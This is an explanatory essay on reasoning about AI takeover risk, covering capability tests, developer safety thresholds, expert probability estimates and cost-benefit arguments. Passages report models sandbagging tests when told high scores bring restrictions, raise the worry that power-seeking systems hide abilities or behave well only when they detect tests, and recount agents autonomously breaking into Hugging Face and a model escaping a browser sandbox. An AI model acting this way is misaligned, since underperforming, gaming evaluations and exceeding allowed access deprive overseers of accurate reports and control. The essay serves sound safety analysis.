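A model may fail a test because the testers did not try hard enough. Models often do much better with carefully written prompts, extra training on similar tasks, or *scaffolding*, software that lets them use tools and work in steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites reports that outsiders used scaffolding to get better cyberattack skills out of some models than tests before release had found. Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. One AI system placed in the top 3% in a hacking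 competition for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. A company under commercial pressure might be tempted to choose the kind of test that its model fails.

The best available remedy is to train the model on human demonstrations of the dangerous task and then test it again. If it still fails, Clymer and colleagues consider that strong evidence that it can't do the task. But there may be too few demonstrations, or the model may be able to do the task in a different way from people. Goemans and colleagues add that a hostile state could have better training data than the testers do, such as a private collection of software flaws.

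Another explanation is sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Those models had an explicit reason to do badly, so the experiments don't show how often models sandbag without one. Sandbagging matters less if the worry is human criminals, but a power-seeking system might also tend to hide its abilities, so the tests could be least reliable for the most dangerous systems.

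A clean result is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when the test is more likely to detect that capability in models that have it. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has capability C, and the test never finds C in a model that lacks it.

| Chance that the test detects C if the model has it | Chance that the model has C after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
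| 50% | 11% |
| 0%, because the model always hides it | 20% |

Even 2.4% may be too high when the risk is a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance that a system causes one while in use. If the inability argument were the only reason to think the system safe, the chances of its four premises being false could total at most 0.1%, or about 1 in 4,000 each. No existing test of AI comes close to justifying that much confidence. But a false premise wouldn't necessarily lead to a catastrophe, because a capable system would still need the propensity and the opportunity to cause one. A very low estimate of risk therefore usually also has to rely on reasons to think the system lacks one of these.

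### Abilities that arrive after the test

Even if its developer does nothing, a model's abilities can change when users connect it to new tools, someone writes better scaffolding, or the model learns from its conversations. Many copies may also do together what one could not, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident, so testing a single copy can miss abilities the group has.

Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety. Testers give a model easier versions of a task such as a cyberattack, as well as the real one. If the model can manage only the easiest versions, small improvements after release are unlikely to make it dangerous. Developers can also keep testing the model and withdraw it if it gets too close to managing the real task.

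A developer can withdraw a model only while it controls the model's weights. Once anyone can download them, copies may exist indefinitely, and the developer cannot recall them. The claim that the model will not gain the missing capabilities before the next test must then hold despite any later improvements in tools and training, whoever makes them.

### An argument that expired within months

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish in the real world. It plausibly attributed this to AI systems' unreliability in long, multi-stage attacks, where they issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, and could not recover from simple errors without human help. However, one reported attack had already come close in the share of work automated. In November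 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people involved only at critical decision points.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) does not call this an end-to-end attack and says only that the agents compromised a third party's systems. The agents were already in a hacking exercise with reduced safeguards, but no person chose Hugging Face as a target or guided them through the attack, which they kept going for days. The weaknesses described in February no longer prevented a serious attack, at least by a large group of agents.

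The February statement was true when it appeared, and it described what people had reported, not what AI could never do. Anyone who took it as evidence that AI lacked the ability could rely on it for about five months. Its evidence was even older, since such reports take months to write.

### Capability thresholds as policy

A capability threshold turns the inability argument into a rule that if a model can do C, its developer must have safeguard S. The developer can rely on inability until the model reaches the threshold, and then needs a control or trustworthiness argument instead. Clymer and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind one of Anthropic's early standards as the claim that AI systems are probably safe if they cannot replicate on their own, or if the company has secured their weights and monitors them well enough.

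The rule doesn't cover inconclusive tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI and Anthropic had no definitive evidence in 2025 that their new models could help a novice make biological weapons, but they could not rule it out, so both added safeguards. In practice, their rule had become "if we cannot show that the model lacks C, then S", which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early warning alerts for its "Critical Capability Levels". Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the company's first model to trigger an alert for chemical and biological risk, and Google DeepMind added further protections.

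OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. An earlier version also had Low and Medium, and *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that these helped people judge how far a model was from the dangerous levels. Without them, a shrinking safety margin is harder to see. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show that it complies with Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

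A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached this level. OpenAI could therefore no longer argue that Astra lacked the ability, although it had not yet shown that the model had it. It showed this over the next few weeks. In one test, Astra took over a well-protected browser, escaped the barrier that isolates the browser from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. On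 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model, and it began releasing the model two days later.

The case for releasing Astra therefore rests on control and trustworthiness. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to stop the remaining requests, about one in 12. OpenAI also tested models in situations like the Hugging Face incident, giving them very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but a model that recognised the situations as tests would get the same result.

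The framework doesn't specify how good the safeguards have to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises it for not stating a level of assurance, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". A threshold with a precise trigger but a vague required response leaves most of the decision to the company.

Anthropic has changed what it will do if its safeguards are inadequate. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old Responsible Scaling Policy combined capability levels with required protections and a commitment to pause. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. People disagree about how firm the pledge had been. A commenter on the post *Responsible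 Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company stops while its rivals continue, a less careful developer may build the same dangerous capability a little later. But the condition will often fail just when a pause would matter, because competition is closest at the frontier. Developers do still pause without a binding promise, as OpenAI did when it stopped some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders can't count on such pauses, so evidence that a model has crossed a threshold is now a weaker guide to what its developer will do.

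### Limits on likelihood and severity

Capability thresholds also leave out how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare them with two alternatives:

| Threshold | What it measures | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing power used in training | The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | A very imperfect guide to risk |
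| Capability | What a model can do | OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | May not keep risk acceptably low |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | In US aviation, failures that prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour | Estimates for AI are highly unreliable |

Koessler and colleagues want companies to set limits on risk and use them to decide where the capability thresholds should go. For example, suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model enables a particular attack. It could estimate the risk as

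P(attack succeeds) = P(someone tries) × P(safeguards fail) × P(success if they fail).

If the chance that someone tries is 1 in 10 and the safeguards would fail 1 time in 10, then keeping the overall risk below 1 in 10,000 requires the chance of success without working safeguards to stay below 1 in 100, which is the capability threshold. If attempts are five times as likely, the threshold drops to 1 in 500. Calculating the threshold shows which assumptions it depends on, whereas a company that sets it by intuition may never state them.

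Koessler and colleagues also think that setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it has already taken is acceptable. But the company could produce an artificially low estimate of its risk, and nobody has a reliable way to check it. They therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and they think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the risk limits. Goemans and colleagues are more sceptical about numbers, and chose a qualitative standard because a quantitative one would suggest more rigour than exists.

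Estimates of takeover risk are less reliable than those for most other AI risks because there are no past cases to learn from. A numerical limit on the risk could still be useful for deciding what evidence would be good enough, even if no company can yet show that it meets the limit.

### Distance as a reason to wait

A broader version of the inability argument is that if AI is far from having dangerous capabilities, governments should spend most of their effort on harms that are already happening. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that superintelligent AI could be extremely dangerous, but argues that there is "still plenty of time" to work on the problem. It cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also says there is no evidence that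 AI agents come close to doing research at the level of an ordinary human technician.

That claim about research was out of date little more than a year later, when OpenAI announced its automated research intern, although AI still does badly at open-ended research. A different problem with the survey is that AI can develop dangerous capabilities before it becomes generally intelligent. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level 14 months after the Brookings commentary, and that designation did not depend on whether Astra was generally intelligent.

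Waiting is sensible only if there will be more time between the warning and the danger than preparation requires, so it matters how quickly models are closing the capability gap. Suppose a dangerous task takes people 16 times as long as the tasks a model can currently do. That gap is four doublings of the model's time horizon. At the average rate since 2019, one doubling every seven months, it would close in 28 months. At Anthropic's more recent estimate of four months per doubling, it would close in 16. A government that needs two years to pass a law and set up a regulator would be ready in the first case and eight months late in the second. Brookings rightly points out that exponential growth cannot continue forever, but a government that waits would have to know that it will stop early enough to leave time to prepare.

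Warning time can also be much shorter than the trend suggests. After a few days of new evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day and released the model less than four weeks later. OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, but a regulator that waited for the announcement would have had to start from nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that loss of control could require "substantial advance preparation" despite the uncertainty.

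Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* gives a different reason to wait: unknowns grow so quickly the further ahead we forecast that planning for distant dangers is impractical. This is a good objection to detailed plans for a particular takeover scenario. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to be confident that the danger is distant, and some preparations don't depend on a forecast. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) recommends building institutions that reduce existing harms and can also address new risks as people learn more about them. For example, the powers to inspect AI companies and investigate accidents would be useful to a government even if takeover never became possible.

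## What "very low likelihood" means in numbers

In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science wrote that many experts saw a "very low likelihood" of existential risk from AI, which could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. Experts' numerical estimates range from about one in a thousand to more likely than not. Much of that spread is real disagreement, but some comes from people answering different questions.

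### Frequencies, beliefs and labels

Some probabilities are measured frequencies. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites hospital studies which imply that staff give the wrong dose in about 1–2% of drug administrations. Researchers can check that figure by counting more doses, but they can't measure the probability of AI takeover this way because no takeover has happened.

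A probability of takeover therefore expresses how confident somebody is that it will happen. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). People can have good or bad reasons for such confidence, and a good forecaster's 10% predictions come true about one time in ten. But a single 10% prediction is compatible with either outcome, so nobody will be able to tell from the outcome whether Hubinger's estimate was right.

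Other experts describe the risk only in words. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes one AI safety researcher who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Readers could reasonably take that to mean 1% or 20%. Some governments publish scales that attach numbers to such words, but the Office did not say it was using one.

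A number can also sound more certain than the person giving it is. In a September 2026 interview, Geoffrey Hinton said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

A probability of takeover means little without a time span. If the risk is the same every year, an annual probability p adds up over n years to

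1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, while a 10% risk between 2026 and 2100 is about 0.14% a year. If the first risk continued at the same annual rate until 2100, the total would be about 54%. But the annual risk of takeover is unlikely to be constant, because it depends on what AI systems can do and where people use them. Someone can therefore consistently think takeover is almost impossible this year and fairly likely this century. Even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe in the next thousand years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024).

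Which outcome a probability refers to matters just as much. People in the field use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, but Axios notes that some mean literal extinction and others include many other outcomes. They would therefore disagree about whether a takeover that leaves everyone alive counts as doom.

Many estimates also depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two of the highest. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thought regulation likely, his overall estimate could be much lower than 70%.

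### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to work out a probability, instead of just stating one, is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith broke the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and assigned each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
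|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power over people would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that look attractive to use anyway | 40% | 21% |
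| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in high-impact ways, for example causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last premise allows that a future run by AI might turn out well. AI takeover requires only the first five premises, so these numbers imply a 5.4% probability of takeover.

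AI capabilities enter the calculation mainly through the first premise, that sufficiently capable systems will exist by 2070. Being certain of that would raise the total only from about 5% to 8%. Being certain as well that people would have strong incentives to use these systems would raise it to 10%. The rest depends on whether developers can make the systems safe and whether people can correct their mistakes. Carlsmith also relies less on rapid self-improvement than some earlier writers, so an estimate like his would not collapse if an intelligence explosion proved impossible.

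The total is very sensitive to modest changes in the premises' probabilities that all go in the same direction. Halving each of Carlsmith's six probabilities divides the total by 2⁶, or 64, to about 0.08%. Halving the probability that each premise is *false* instead raises the total to about 29%. Two people who disagree only moderately about each premise could therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of more than 300.

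People make two opposite errors with arguments like this.

One mistake is to forget that all the steps must hold. A detailed story can seem more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. If six steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all six happen is about 26%, so someone who finds each step of a takeover story plausible may still be wrong to find the whole story plausible.

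The other error is to multiply probabilities that are too low. Suppose two steps each have a 40% chance when considered separately. Multiplying gives 16%, but if both depend mostly on whether AI alignment is hard, learning that the first happened might raise the chance of the second to 80%, and the correct answer would be 32%. Carlsmith asks for these conditional probabilities, so his multiplication is valid, but he warns that it is hard to imagine really having learned that the earlier premises are true.

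Premises 4 and 5 probably have such a common cause. Carlsmith thinks people might contain a series of worsening failures and respond with product recalls, new laws or international agreements. This is one reason not to give premise 5 a much higher probability. If AI capabilities grew very quickly, these failures would be harder to prevent, and people would have less time to learn from them.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one scenario also leaves out other scenarios. Carlsmith estimated the risk from misaligned systems that seek power, and said there were many other reasons to worry about AI. If people could also lose control irreversibly by relying on AI too much, the total risk would be higher. For example, an independent 3% risk would raise a total of 5% to nearly 8%.

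The number of steps in an argument is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rearranges Carlsmith's argument and makes situational awareness a separate precondition. Splitting an argument into more steps shouldn't change the final probability, but it tends to lower it if people are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain. Ten steps at 90% each give about 35%, even if someone considering them together would have said 60%.

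Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable" and asked readers to hold the numbers very lightly. In May 2022, about a year after publishing it, he raised it to more than 10%. Increasing each of the first five probabilities by only about 15% of its value would be enough to produce this doubling. He gave numbers because he thought phrases such as "significant risk" make it harder to see where people disagree.

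### What the surveys found

Several groups have asked larger numbers of people for their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It compared the forecasts of specialists with those of superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on shorter-range questions. For a follow-up study in April and May 2023, FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. It summarised the study, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

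AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) describes the results.

The newest of the larger studies is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from MIT. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds in late 2025.

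| Study | People asked | Outcome and period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI specialists | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Roots of Disagreement, 2023 | Sceptical group, mostly superforecasters | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Roots of Disagreement, 2023 | Concerned group, all specialists | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
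| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no period | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers, from a survey of 1,580 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Experts on the risk, from a panel of 272 | More than a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

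In the tournament, the specialists' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. Neither group is clearly more reliable. The specialists know more about AI, but people who already worry about AI may be more likely to enter the field. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting what will happen by 2100.

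### Why evidence has not closed the gap

The participants in the 2023 follow-up spent weeks discussing their disagreement, but neither side moved much towards the other. They also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. By their estimates, learning the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point on average.

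This seems surprisingly little if takeover depends on dangerous capabilities, but the arithmetic helps explain it. Suppose tests would find a dangerous capability in 90% of futures that end in catastrophe and 50% of those that don't.

| | Before the tests | If the tests find the capability | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.12% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Concerned person | 20% | 31% | 5% |

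On these invented figures, a positive result makes both people more worried but widens the gap between their estimates in percentage points. The sceptic would reach 20% only if the result were about 200 times as likely in a future that ends in catastrophe as in one that doesn't. No capability test could be that decisive, because in many futures AI gains dangerous abilities and people stay in control. So the progress AI systems had made by 2026 doesn't have to bring the two sides together, even if they agree on what the tests show.

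The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of outcomes. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the disagreement about this century therefore seems to be about how soon things could go badly wrong.

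### How much the AI Impacts figures show

The AI Impacts survey comes closest to showing what ordinary AI researchers think. Portfolio combines three versions of the survey's question and reports that 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance. The mean is well above the median because some respondents gave very high answers.

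AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and about 10% replied. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. If those who would say 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would still be a large minority of the researchers invited, at about 34% rather than 51%. The survey could also understate how worried researchers are. AI Impacts thinks it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, and some of them are among the most worried.

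Estimates can vary widely depending on who is asked. Among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, the median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the audience at a Harvard event on the subject were asked a slightly altered version of the same question before it began, their median answer was in the 40–60% range.

There is good evidence that researchers' answers also depend on how the questions are worded. In the latest round, they expected machines to be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect AI to be able to automate every *occupation* until 2098, and it is hard to see how both could be right. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to an earlier round. He told Scientific American (*AI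 Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions were asked from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some asked people to assume that AI would surpass humans at every task.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers mentioned existential risk when asked an open question about their worries, fewer than mentioned misinformation or jobs. This doesn't contradict AI Impacts' findings, because someone can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and still worry more about harms that are nearly certain. The 3% and the 51% measure different things, and neither is the share of researchers who "believe in" AI takeover.

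### A much lower bar for catastrophe

The Delphi study produced the most alarming figures, but they are estimates of catastrophic harm, not of takeover. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or did more than $100 billion of damage. A single very bad hurricane can cost that much. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, which would be a terrible disaster but leave humanity's future largely intact.

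The risk in the table, "dangerous capabilities", covers human misuse and accidents as well as misaligned AI. The experts separately put the probability of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals at about 17%. They thought practical, cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments to reduce the risks would lower this to 9%, and the figure for dangerous capabilities to 12%.

Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They note that earlier forecasting tournaments used a threshold of about 800 million deaths and produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030. The highest of those estimates is about 60 times lower than 21.5%, but much of the difference probably comes from how catastrophe was defined. Adding up the probabilities for the study's 24 risks would also be a mistake, because one cyberattack could count under several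 of them and the experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

### Whether "very low" still describes expert opinion

It is probably still true that *many* experts think the risk is very low. Nearly half of the AI Impacts respondents put it below 10%, and the superforecasters' median was under 1%. The claim is easier to defend over a short period, since estimates of the chance of a takeover-scale disaster by 2030 were well below 1%, though those estimates predate the events of 2026.

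The median researcher's answer doubled in a year to 10%, which is no longer close to what most people mean by "very low", so it would be misleading to say that experts in general think the risk is very low. These researchers answered about 19 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Evidence from after the incident is weaker. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews conducted in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible. The sample is small, and a "major risk" that is "very plausible" could correspond to almost any probability of catastrophe.

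### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of similar cases, and astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid using physics, but they argued that forecasters of AI takeover have no similar past events or comparable theory to work from. The estimates therefore rest on individual judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not restrict people's freedom based on such guesses.

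They also argued that a forecaster's good record doesn't help much here, because skill at predicting rare events is very hard to measure. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, another gives 0.1%, and none of the disasters happens. The probability of that result is 37% under the first forecaster's estimates and 90% under the second's, so it favours the second by a factor of only about 2.5. It would take several hundred such questions to tell them apart reliably. A forecaster could therefore overstate every extreme risk tenfold and still keep an excellent reputation.

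Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She said that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. An estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade fails this test, since surviving the decade would not disprove it. But researchers can investigate some of the claims behind such an estimate, such as whether AI systems can copy themselves, or resist shutdown when nobody has told them to.

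*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) had already given what seems to be the best reply. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that the launch was dangerous. They had no large statistical trials to support a probability either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and based on the qualitative judgement of experts. People cannot avoid relying on such judgements when doing nothing is one of the options.

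This reply is right that a government that leaves AI development alone is acting as if the risk is low enough to accept, even if it refuses to name a number. But the *Challenger* engineers knew a good deal about how the shuttle's seals behaved in the cold, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how a takeover would unfold. The reply also leaves open which number a government should use. The two groups' estimates in FRI's follow-up study differed by a factor of more than 150, so calculations based on them could lead to almost opposite recommendations.

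Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against policies, such as a long ban on AI development, that are justified only if the probability is above a certain level. It has much less force against policies that make sense at both 0.1% and 20%. Probability estimates can still help people see which of their assumptions differ, as Carlsmith hoped. It is also possible to choose a policy without a credible probability, as the precautionary principle tries to do.

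### How far to trust a very small probability

A different problem arises when someone claims that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Ord and colleagues point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind the calculation is sound. The argument might rest on a bad theory, apply a good theory badly, or contain a mistake in the arithmetic. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

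P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that its argument is unsound, and if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. The true risk is 11 times what the report claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong. Making the report's own calculation more precise would hardly help. Even if it had concluded that the catastrophe was impossible, the risk would still be 10 in a million.

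Assuming a 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though most were small. Careful teams also make simple mistakes, as when NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

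Allowing for mistakes nearly always raises a probability of one in a million, because it has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. A risk of 30% could just as easily go down as up. The same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates. Someone who has an argument that AI takeover is 99% likely, thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and would otherwise put the risk at 30%, should estimate the risk at about 92%.

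The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are is 1 in 10,000. In the example above, the total would fall from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million, as long as either argument alone is enough to establish the low figure. The total would fall much less if both arguments relied on the same tests or the same theory.

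Ord and colleagues developed their method with the Large Hadron Collider in mind, because some people feared its collisions might destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster involving black holes. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a number that small. But suppose there were a one-in-a-million chance that the physicists were badly wrong, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if they were. The risk would be 10⁻¹⁵, which is vastly larger than 10⁻⁴⁰ but still tiny, so showing that an estimate is too low doesn't show that the risk is worth worrying about.

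The weak point of the method is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. This is usually another degree of belief, and a critic can make almost any activity look dangerous by choosing a high value for it. If an argument for safety fails, we are left with whatever we would have believed without it, because the failure alone is not evidence of danger. Without the argument, we would still believe the risk from particle collisions is very low, but it is much harder to say what we would believe about building machines more capable than ourselves.

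The correction matters most to people who are confident that the risk of AI takeover is negligible. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind the sceptical group's 0.12% is badly flawed, and the risk would then be 5%, the total is about 0.6%, five times the original figure. Carlsmith's 5% would not change under the same assumptions. An estimate of one in a million that rested only on an inability argument would be much less reliable, because the chance that at least one of the argument's premises is false is far greater than one in a million.

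## Why a small probability can justify large spending

A government can think that AI takeover is very unlikely and still have good reason to spend a lot of money on preventing it. The usual argument has three premises:

1. The loss would be very large.
2. Some action would lower its probability.
3. That reduction is worth more than the action costs.

If all three are true, the government should take the action. Suppose a catastrophe would kill N people, each life has a value V, and an action that costs C lowers the probability of the catastrophe by Δp. The action is worthwhile if

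Δp × N × V > C.

This formula uses the amount by which an action lowers the probability of the catastrophe, not the probability itself. But the probability limits how large that reduction can be, since a total risk of 1 in 100,000 can't be cut by 1 in 10,000. At the sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12% by 2100, a cut of that size would be possible, although it would mean removing about a twelfth of the risk.

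### Putting a price on small risks

To compare lives with money, governments use the *value of a statistical life*, which is the amount a large group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one death on average. Economists estimate this value by asking people what they would pay or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a figure of $13.2 million for 2023 and, after later updates, $14.2 million for 2025.

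If a country of 340 million people can cut the chance that its whole population dies by 1 in 10,000, doing so saves 34,000 lives in expectation. At $13 million per life, that is worth about $440 billion. The action will almost certainly save nobody, and its value comes from the 1 in 10,000 chance that it saves the whole population.

| Cut in the chance of everyone's death | Expected lives saved | Value at $13 million each |
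|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 | $442 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,400 | $44 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 340 | $4.4 billion |

A $100 billion programme would break even if it cut the risk by about 1 in 44,000. It would easily pay for itself if the cut were 1 in 10,000, but not if it were 1 in 100,000, and nobody can measure effects on takeover risk precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

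The method only makes sense for small changes in risk, because at $13 million each, 340 million lives come to more than 140 times what the US economy produces in a year, and no country could pay that. It also counts only deaths, so a takeover that left everyone alive would count as no loss.

### Posner's *Catastrophe*

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, applied this kind of reasoning to the end of the world in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). According to *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), Posner examined asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism, and argued that all four deserved more thought and action than they were getting. AI wasn't one of the four, although Labyrinth Books' description of the book includes "conquest by superintelligent robots" among the possible extinction events.

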